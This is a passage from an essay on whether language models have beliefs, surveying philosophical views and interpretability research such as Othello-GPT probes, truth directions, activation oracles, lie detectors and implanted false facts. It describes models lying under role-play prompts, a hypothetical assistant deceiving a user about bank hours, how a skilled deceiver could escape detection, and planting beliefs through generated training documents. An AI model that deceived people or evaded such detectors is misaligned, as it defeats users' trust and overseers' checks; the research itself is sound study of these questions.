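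An argument by the philosopher Grace Helton gives stronger support for locating a model's beliefs in the conversation rather than in its weights. She holds that someone has a belief only if they can change it in response to strong evidence against it. A network's weights normally stay fixed after training, so on her view they would store no beliefs, however much information they contain. But a chatbot can accept a correction and use it for the rest of the conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that, if Helton is right, a model may therefore have active beliefs while it is running but no standing ones.

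Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, rules out the abstract model as the believer because abstract things can't cause anything. He takes the believer to be a physical copy of the model running on a server, though he allows that there may be a case for something that exists only during one chat. Chalmers thinks we talk to a virtual entity that belongs to a thread of conversation and its memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. This fits how these services work, since one conversation can move between machines and one machine can serve many conversations. It also makes sense of Priya's assistant, which knows about her week because her messages are in its thread. The view is harder to apply if the company replaces the network halfway through, because the thread would continue but many of the beliefs it drew from the old network might not.

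Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers several questions and then says the object was a pencil. If we rerun the last step, it may say a toothbrush instead, which fits the earlier answers just as well. The character claimed to have an object in mind, but nothing had settled which object it was. A recent model that reasons before it speaks could write down "pencil" at the start, and its answer would then probably stay the same.

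On this view, when a model plays a cheerful clerk at a branch that never closes, the clerk believes that the branch is open, in the way that Hamlet believes his uncle is a murderer, but the model need not believe it. This explains well how one network can express so many incompatible opinions. But unlike Hamlet, a model with the right tools can act outside the fiction, for example by adding an appointment to Priya's calendar. Shanahan himself observes that we can't usefully ask a simple chatbot whether the pot in front of us is full of water. A system with a camera could look, and one that can also search the web or run code could act on what it finds, so he is more willing to speak of beliefs in those cases.

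### Make-believe

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) holds that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless, and that we treat them as meaningful in a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character and its text is a prop. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him write the program ELIZA, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Weizenbaum saw this as delusional thinking. Mallory thinks it more likely that she knew ELIZA was a program and was imagining a listener, as a child imagines that a doll is a baby.

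Make-believe of this kind can also teach us things. If someone tells you that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you learn where the town is by imagining Italy as a boot. In the same way, we can learn the capital of Burkina Faso by pretending that a chatbot is telling us.

*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum post that draws on Chalmers, gives a reason not to compare language models to fictional characters. Frodo may move us, but only because Tolkien wrote a story, whereas a language model responds to our own words. The post instead compares a language model to a website's shopping cart, which exists on computers around the world and is no less real for being virtual. This is a good reply to anyone who says there is nothing there to talk to, but it doesn't show that a language model has beliefs, since a shopping cart has none.

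Mallory meant his theory only for the chatbots of the time, and allowed that future systems might have intentions. The theory would be harder to apply to an agent that rearranges Priya's week. If we can reliably predict when the agent will move the trip by making believe that it thinks the branch is closed, Dennett would say that we have found a real pattern, and calling the belief a pretence would then add nothing to the explanation.

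### From right answers to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the opposite extreme. They argue from what anyone can observe ChatGPT doing to the conclusion that it has a mind much like ours:

1. ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them. Asked for the capital of France, it tells us that it is Paris.
2. Anything that reliably and correctly answers a range of questions on a topic knows things about that topic.
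3. Anything that knows something also believes it.
4. Answering a question is an action, and anything that acts has intentions and goals.
5. Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.
6. So ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

They deny that a model's strange mistakes count against this. Children give irrelevant answers, make things up and sometimes walk off mid-conversation, and nobody concludes that they have no minds. This is right about occasional failures, but failures can still matter if they are so frequent or disorderly that no set of beliefs predicts what the system will do. Smolin and Wilder tested that possibility.

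The argument depends mainly on its first premise. We say that a pocket calculator gives the right answer without implying that it intended to tell us anything. If the premise uses "answers" in this thin sense, the later steps don't follow. If it means performing a speech act, as a person does, sceptics will deny that anyone has simply observed a language model doing so. Cappelen and Dever reply that we find out about other people's minds in just this way, without a theory of the mind or a look inside their heads. That fairly describes how we treat people, but we can safely infer a person's knowledge and goals from her answers partly because she is so much like us. Ludwig observed that an interpreter who relies on such a resemblance is assuming more than behaviour can show.

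The steps in Cappelen and Dever's argument need not all be equally strong. Block's machine, which looks up every remark in an enormous list, would reliably answer questions about France. Someone who thinks the machine knows nothing has to deny that step 2 is always true. Cappelen and Dever can accept this, because they claim only that such inferences are reasonable. For systems not built from such a list, the inference from varied and correct answers to some kind of knowledge looks reasonable. The inference from answers to goals looks weaker, and Frankish rejects most of it.

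### The chat game

Frankish deliberately adopts Dennett's theory, the one on which models most easily count as having beliefs, and asks what it implies. In an informal test, he asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married and got the answer Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac had been in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride had been, and which town Sally should visit to see where her favourite author, Balzac, was married. The replies were all consistent with the first answer. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted them without attributing to the model the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, and by that standard the model has millions of beliefs.

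Alongside these beliefs, Frankish credits a language model with only one basic desire, which is to play the "chat game". This is a game for one player that consists of giving cooperative replies to text from an unknown source. He compares the model to a chess computer, which we can understand perfectly well by supposing that it wants to play chess. People want to inform, warn or comfort each other because they are social animals with needs. A language model has no needs, so Frankish sees no reason to credit it with wanting any of these things. In his view, it therefore never really asserts or advises, and it told him about Berdychiv because this was a good move in the game.

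If a remark about Balzac is only a move in a game, the model's beliefs might be about sentences rather than about Balzac. It might believe only that "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is a good sentence to use in this sort of conversation. Frankish suspects that both descriptions would predict the same replies, and that on Dennett's approach they would then be two ways of recording the same facts. They would be like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, though this equivalence would trouble anyone who wanted to know whether a model thinks about the world at all.

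Frankish attributes more desires to people than to language models because people's speech is part of a much larger pattern of behaviour. This is a good reason, but it now applies to some AI systems too. If an assistant looks up a branch's hours, moves a trip and warns Priya by email, we can predict more of its behaviour by assuming that it wants her trip to succeed than by assuming that it wants to produce cooperative text. For example, we would expect it to send a second email if the first one bounced. Frankish could still say that the assistant has no needs of its own. However, Dennett's test requires only that attributing a desire improves our predictions, and a chess computer passes it even though it has no need to win.

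### Users' goals, memory and unstable answers

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models probably represent the world, but that the evidence from their behaviour doesn't settle whether they have beliefs and desires. They were impressed by coding agents, which can divide a large job into parts, write and test programs, and try something else when a plan fails. On the other side, they note that users supply the agents' goals, that the agents start each session without any memory of earlier ones, and that small changes to a prompt can greatly change what they do.

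A goal isn't obviously less real because it came from somebody else. If a new clerk wants to balance the accounts because her manager told her to, that desire still explains what she does that afternoon. The worry is presumably that an agent's desires add nothing to its instructions, so that anyone who knew the instructions could predict what it would do. But as of late 2026, some agents begin tasks without being asked. If one notices that Priya's branch has changed its hours and moves her trip before she has seen the news, her last instruction doesn't explain this. A standing aim of being useful to her would, and it matters little to that explanation that the aim came from her request or the developers' training.

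Lack of memory was never a strong reason to deny that models have beliefs, since a person with severe amnesia may believe for ten minutes that the bank is closed and then lose the belief. The lack of memory did suggest that a model's beliefs did not last or accumulate, but some agents of late 2026 keep a memory from one session to the next, often as notes that they read before starting work. In 1998 Andy Clark and Chalmers argued that a man with Alzheimer's disease who always consults his notebook can believe that a museum is on 53rd Street because the address is written there. If they were right, an agent's notes can also hold its beliefs, provided that the agent relies on them as steadily as the man relies on his notebook. Such notes also extend Chalmers's thread well beyond a single conversation.

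Prompt sensitivity is harder to dismiss, and Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current training gives models shallow habits instead of a settled order of values. An agent might then have a patchwork of tendencies, some from its training text and others from later training, the developer's instructions or the user's. Memory and initiative would not fix this, because an agent could keep excellent notes and still interpret them differently depending on how someone phrased a request.

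Smolin and Wilder provide some evidence that the problem has shrunk in strong models, at least for decisions about a single unknown. They fitted their method to two of the three ways of wording a decision, then used it to predict what models would do with the third. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but got noticeably worse for weaker ones.

Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies to the argument from instability. The first is that each session creates a separate agent. A model that writes a poem on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday has no stable interest in either, but Tuesday's agent may still want to win. This fits Chalmers's view and is plausible for differences between conversations, but not for an agent that changes its mind within one conversation because a question was rephrased. The second reply is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user,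 explains all the different answers, some of which are lies. This could be true, but an interpreter needs an independent way to tell when a model is lying. Otherwise she can protect almost any hypothesis about what the model believes by calling awkward answers lies.

### Whether anyone lied

Developers want a detector that warns them when a model is deceiving people. To test it, they need examples that they can confidently label as honest or deceptive, and Smith and colleagues argue that developers don't yet have such examples. The researchers worry most about systematic attempts to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. This kind of deception requires more than a false statement, since the speaker may be mistaken, and more than a misleading appearance, which even a stick insect has. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden may simply have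 learned that whining gets the door opened. To call the dog deceptive, we have to say something about what it believes and what it wants its owner to believe.

We can make a good guess at what an animal wants, because most animals are trying to feed, flee, fight or mate. Smith and colleagues point out that there is no similar agreement about what models want. If we don't know what a model wants, we can't easily infer what it believes from what it does. We then face Davidson's problem again, without much of the knowledge that helps us with people and dogs.

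Role play makes this worse. In one prompt from MASK, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. There has been one, but Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure. MASK would count this as dishonest. But Gemini also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was likely to write prompts like these, it very often suggested an AI safety researcher. Gemini may have been playing a part, much like an actor who says on stage that the documents are safe and isn't lying to the audience.

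In other cases, a prompt may change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, it kept to this under most questioning. When they told it to stop playing a character from MASK, however, it almost always went back to saying it was Gemini. They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed its belief about its own identity. If so, it was honest when it called itself Qwen, even though it gives a different answer in other conversations. They also considered whether it was just following instructions more persistently, and found that telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

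This is a serious problem for MASK and similar tests. A conflict between a model's neutral answer and its answer under pressure shows a lie only if the same believer kept the same belief throughout. If each conversation has its own believer, two conflicting answers may both be sincere. If the character is the believer, the secret service agent lied to the President, but the model that played the agent may not have deceived anyone. And if Frankish is right that models never assert anything, neither answer was a lie, though a user who relied on one could still form a false belief.

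Agents offer better evidence, because they can do things that conflict with what they say. If Priya's assistant tells her the branch is open on Saturday, but quietly arranges for a colleague's cheque to be deposited on Friday because "Saturday is no good", it seems to believe the branch is closed on Saturday. To show that it was deceiving her, we would also have to find out what it would do if she already knew the opening hours. A model that was good at deception could give the same false answer however the question was worded, and avoid any action that gave it away. An observer with only its words and actions as evidence would then have no reason to think it believed anything other than what it said.

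## Looking for beliefs inside language models

The company that built Priya's assistant has evidence that Priya doesn't have. Its engineers can record every activation in the network while the assistant plans her week. They can then change one activation, run the request again and see whether the assistant schedules her trip to the bank for a different time. They might hope to use an internal record that the branch is closed on Saturdays to identify the assistant's belief, without first deciding which of its sentences to trust. They would need a way to find such a record and a reason to think it was about the branch.

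### Thought logging

Chalmers calls this project propositional interpretability, which means explaining what an AI system does in terms of its attitudes to propositions. Much existing work finds concepts instead. Researchers at Anthropic, for example, trained a second network to describe the activations of their model Claude 3 Sonnet using 34 million units, only a small fraction of which are active at a time. One unit responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. But knowing which concepts are active isn't enough to identify the model's attitude. If units for banks, Saturdays and closing are all active, the model may be judging that the bank is closed on Saturday, supposing it, or denying it.

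Chalmers therefore sets researchers the goal of building a thought logger. It would use facts about the algorithm a system is running and relevant facts about its surroundings to list the system's attitudes over time. His toy log for a chess program has four entries: the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of moving it there, and the move itself. A complete log might never end, because anyone who believes that p arguably also believes that p or q, whatever q is. Chalmers suggests listing only active judgements, or only the most important attitudes.

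This is Lewis's problem about Karl, with a computer in Karl's place. Nobody could really know all the physical facts about Karl, but engineers can know nearly all the computational facts about a neural network. Chalmers also takes a format for log entries from Lewis. Each entry gives the attitude, its strength, the time, and a sentence that expresses the proposition. The sentence may be in our language or the subject's, but the entry is useful only to someone who understands that sentence.

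To write the entries, we need a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of principle in such theories. According to information principles, a state represents whatever it correlates with, so a brain cell that fires when a vertical edge is in view represents vertical edges. According to use principles, what a state represents depends on what it leads the system to do. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but the tree doesn't use that information, so it would be odd to say that the tree has a belief about its age. Chalmers reports that information principles work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts like democracy, while use principles often allow several answers. Many theorists now combine the two.

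A model's written reasoning is incomplete evidence of its thinking, because models can do more and more thinking without writing it down, as Smith and colleagues point out.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

The board game Othello provides the clearest example of researchers finding information inside a network and then showing that the network uses it. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player has to know what is on the board.

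In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. After training on 20 million random games, it predicted an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorizing games does not explain this accuracy. Li and colleagues also picked one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

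They then looked for the board inside the network:

1. They ran the network on many games and recorded its activations after each move.
2. They used the rules to work out whether each square was black, white or empty at that point.
3. They trained a probe, which is a small separate classifier, to predict the contents of each square from the activations alone.
4. They tested the probe on examples it had not seen.

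The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the squares. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26.2% when used on an untrained network, so most of the probe's success depended on what Othello-GPT had learned.

This showed that the activations carried information about the board. To test whether the network used it, Li and colleagues edited the activations. For example, they might take a white disc on E6 and adjust the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated the edit in each later layer because the network would otherwise partly undo it using information from earlier in the game. Then they let the network finish its prediction and compared the result with the legal moves on the edited board.

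In 1,000 test cases, the network's predictions after the edit contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without it, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could produce the edited board, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network received the same list of moves as before, but its predictions now fitted the edited board.

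In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy on a test that used no labelled examples.

These results are strong evidence that a network trained only to predict the next token can build and use a model of the situation behind the tokens. It is less clear whether Othello-GPT believes there is a black disc on E6. It uses its representation of the board only to predict moves, much as Evans's rat used what it had learned only to avoid the poisoned food. A language model might use the same piece of information for many purposes, which would make it a better candidate for belief.

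### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking inside a language model for a representation of truth, by which they mean a way the model marks sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely, and uses the marks to produce its text. They propose this partly because they doubt that the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs, such as offering bets, will work on a model we can't pay. Smolin and Wilder's later success with imaginary bets suggests they were too pessimistic about strong models.

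They set out four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the beliefs we decode are mostly true on subjects where we would expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: the beliefs are roughly consistent, extend to sentences containing words like "and" and "not", and do not change when we rephrase a sentence. The model should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same mark as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
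- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, in a way that suits a belief, when it produces text.

Herrmann and Levinstein explicitly connect accuracy with the principle of charity, and want to start with plain matters, such as whether it is raining. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, which would be closer to Lewis's version of charity, but decided that reasonableness was too hard to test.

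They illustrate use with an imagined experiment. It is raining, and we ask a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It recommends the umbrella. We then shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false. If it now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence it was using the representation as a belief.

No single condition is enough. Researchers can test a probe's accuracy only on sentences whose truth value they are sure of, and many of the true ones will also be easy to check online and widely believed in the West. A probe that is accurate on these sentences may have found one of those properties instead of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is mainly for the researcher's convenience. A model that tracked truth differently for every topic would still have beliefs in some sense, but we could not easily read them. An interpretationist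 has no reason to think such a model believes any less.

### From one truth direction to two

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe to use a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) puts its average accuracy at 71% to 83%. But the statements were all affirmative, like "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations, such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. Some training on other negated sentences did not fix this. The probe therefore failed the coherence condition, although it had met the accuracy condition on its own data.

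Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found more orderly structure in larger models. A model's activations for a statement define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and true statements tended to lie further along a certain direction in this space than false ones. A simple way to find the direction is to subtract the average position of the false statements from the average position of the true ones. By editing activations along this direction, Marks and Tegmark could change whether the model treated a statement as true, which is evidence of use as well as accuracy. However, the direction for affirmative statements about cities differed from the direction for negated ones, which counts against uniformity.

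Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation, which Friedman and Duede (2026) describe in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They found two directions. One tracks truth in general, while the other also depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. Made-up numbers show how this could mislead a probe:

| Statement | General direction | Direction affected by negation | Sum |
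|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

If researchers train a probe only on affirmative statements, the training data don't favor either direction, and the probe may add the two together. It will then classify the first two statements correctly but do no better than chance on the others, much as Azaria and Mitchell's probe did. A probe that uses only the general direction will classify all four correctly.

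Some sentences are neither true nor false. "The bank is closed" has no definite truth value when nobody has said which bank, but an ordinary truth probe can classify it only as true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a probe with a third category for such sentences.

Lies are a harder test. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared four lie detectors on models prompted to lie and on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. Two detectors were probes, one used the probabilities of the model's output tokens, and one was a language model that read the tested model's written reasoning. When the models were prompted to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the probes and the detector based on output probabilities did much worse. The detector that read the reasoning had an average accuracy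 of 82% across lies and honest answers, but Cooney had verified the hidden beliefs by finding them in the models' reasoning, which favoured that detector. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Implanted facts

Some researchers try to give a model a belief, because they would have a better test if they knew in advance what it believed. An early method alters a small part of the network. Chalmers describes work in which researchers changed the stored location of the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". This failure makes it hard to say that the model believes the tower is in Rome.

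In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models believe such facts. They tried to implant 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Another claim was that cakes are normally baked at 450°F, when the standard temperature is about 350°F. They compared three methods: asserting the claim persuasively in the prompt, editing particular parts of the network, and training the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the claim for granted.

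The researchers first tested whether a model applied the claim without being asked about it. For the cake temperature, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. They then challenged the claim, either by telling the model that its training had included something false and asking what it actually believed, or by having a second model argue against it over four turns.

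Editing parts of the network mostly failed. Prompted models used the claim in their work but often gave it up under pressure. Models trained on documents usually kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model of it. They were less consistent about the most absurd claims. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

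Slocum and colleagues also trained a standard truth probe on general knowledge. Except for the most absurd claims, it mostly classified the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false, both in prompted models and in models trained on documents. The probe therefore gave much the same results for a model that would drop the claim when challenged as for one that would defend it.

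A stricter probe did better. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They then classified each of the 60 with a probe trained on the other 59. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed only claims about recent events that had been implanted by training on documents: all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. But Slocum and colleagues warn that a model may represent a claim differently without disbelieving it. Their generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of this.

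The experiment is a good way to study belief, but it does not provide the known starting point that researchers wanted. Smith and colleagues observe that researchers still have to check whether the model holds the implanted belief, using the same methods they would use for any other belief.

### Asking another model

Most truth probes answer only one question, but a thought logger would have to answer any number of them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, which they call oracles, to answer questions in English about another model's activations. They record activations from that model, insert them into the oracle's processing at placeholder tokens, and ask a question such as "Is this statement true?" They trained the oracles on about a million examples, which involved answering questions about a model's hidden instructions, classifying a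 text, or predicting the words just before or after the ones the activations came from.

One test used 20 models that researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another test, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented biographies, gave them only a person's name, and asked the oracle about details such as the person's favourite food. The oracle was right about 14% of the time for three openly available models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

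This is impressive, because the oracles had never seen activations from the altered models and the answers were nowhere in the text. But most of the answers were wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues say that the oracles often guess without any sign of uncertainty. The answers also don't explain how the first model works. An oracle is the closest thing so far to Chalmers's thought logger, because an engineer can ask it anything. But its answers are sentences produced by another language model, so she has to interpret the oracle as well.

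### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede object that even a representation that meets all four conditions might not be a belief. It might be what the philosopher Michael Bratman called acceptance, which is treating something as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. Inés may think a plank will probably hold her weight and still plan the job as if it won't, because the drop is ten metres. If the plank were across two bricks, she would walk on it. Her belief about the plank is the same in both cases, but what she accepts depends on how bad a mistake would be.

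Acceptances guide behaviour, have to fit together reasonably well, can concern any subject, and may often be true, so Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can distinguish them from beliefs. Philosophers usually tell the two apart by changing the evidence and the practical stakes separately and watching what the person does. We could do this with Priya's assistant. Suppose it avoids Saturday, and we tell it that she will be walking past the bank anyway, so she would lose nothing if the branch were closed. If it now chooses Saturday, it may only have been accepting that the branch was closed. If it changes its plan only when we show it a notice with new opening hours, it probably believed that the branch was closed.

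They therefore want researchers to begin with behaviour in many settings, varying a model's instructions, tools, prompts and earlier conversation. They draw on an argument about neuroscience by John Krakauer and colleagues, who discuss fish that sense objects with a weak electric field. Researchers had studied the fish by applying electrical signals to the whole body. They realised that prey produce much narrower signals only after watching the fish catch prey. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they had missed.

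The experiments with implanted facts support Friedman and Duede's objection. A prompted model that uses the false cake temperature until someone challenges it closely resembles a model that accepts the claim for the length of a conversation, and the standard probe did not distinguish it from one with a more stable belief. Results from the stricter probe suggest that the difference may still be detectable inside the model. But to train a probe to recognise acceptance, researchers would need examples already labelled as belief or acceptance, and those labels would have to come from behaviour. Once trained, such a probe might help when behaviour is uninformative, for example when a model deceives people consistently. The objection is therefore a good reason to study behaviour first, but not to stop studying models' internals.

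### What the labels assume

Labels also matter at a more basic level because they rest on an assumption about meaning. A researcher who labels "Penguins cannot fly" as true has to assume that the model uses the words as she does, just as she would when interpreting its answers. This assumption is usually safe with a model that learned from English text, but not always.

If a developer swapped the words "ketch" and "yawl" throughout a model's training text, a truth probe might group "A ketch has its smaller mast in front of the rudder" with the model's false sentences. The researcher could conclude that the model is wrong about ketches, or that it means yawls by "ketch". The probe's result fits both explanations, as did your companion's first remark about the passing boat. To choose between them, the researcher would have to consider what else the model does with the words, including how it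 labels photographs.

Some methods need no labels for truth. Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a way of assigning a number p to each sentence, based on the model's activations, so that a sentence and its negation always add up to 1:

p(s) + p(not-s) = 1

A researcher can use this without knowing whether s is true. But she has to know which sentence is the negation of which, as Davidson's interpreter had to find out what "nicht" meant. And if p meets the requirement, so does its opposite, q = 1 − p:

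q(s) + q(not-s) = 2 − [p(s) + p(not-s)] = 1

The requirement does not distinguish what the model believes from what it disbelieves. A researcher can decide which is which by assuming that the model is right about most simple matters, but this is the principle of charity again. Herrmann and Levinstein add that many other properties also fit the requirement, such as being believed by most Westerners.

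Othello-GPT needs much less interpretation. Li and colleagues had to know the rules of the game and which token stood for which square, but they did not need a theory of a language. Their choice of labels still mattered. Their linear probes, which just add up weighted activations, never got the error rate below 20%, so they concluded that the network represented the board in a complicated way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simple representation by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Friedman and Duede take this as a warning that researchers may project their own concepts onto a model. The case also gives a good reason to want evidence from inside a network, because such evidence corrected the researchers' first interpretation.

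Internal evidence may still leave the exact content of a belief open. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at the office without a keycard and says it is at home. This person's belief could be that the keycard is in the bedroom, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface. Several of these answers may predict the same behaviour, and they doubt that there is always a further fact about which is right. A thought logger would have to print one of them anyway, so it might report a more definite belief than the person has.

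Two people's beliefs may differ only because their surroundings differ. If Burge is right, no brain scan could show whether his patient believed he had arthritis or tharthritis in his thigh. Chalmers recognises that many philosophers think the content of a mental state depends on the surroundings in this way. He suggests giving the thought logger facts about the surroundings or, where these are unavailable, replacing words like "water" with descriptions like "the clear liquid around here". For the patient, the description might be "the disease that doctors here call 'arthritis'", and a reader of the log would have to find out what those doctors mean by the word.
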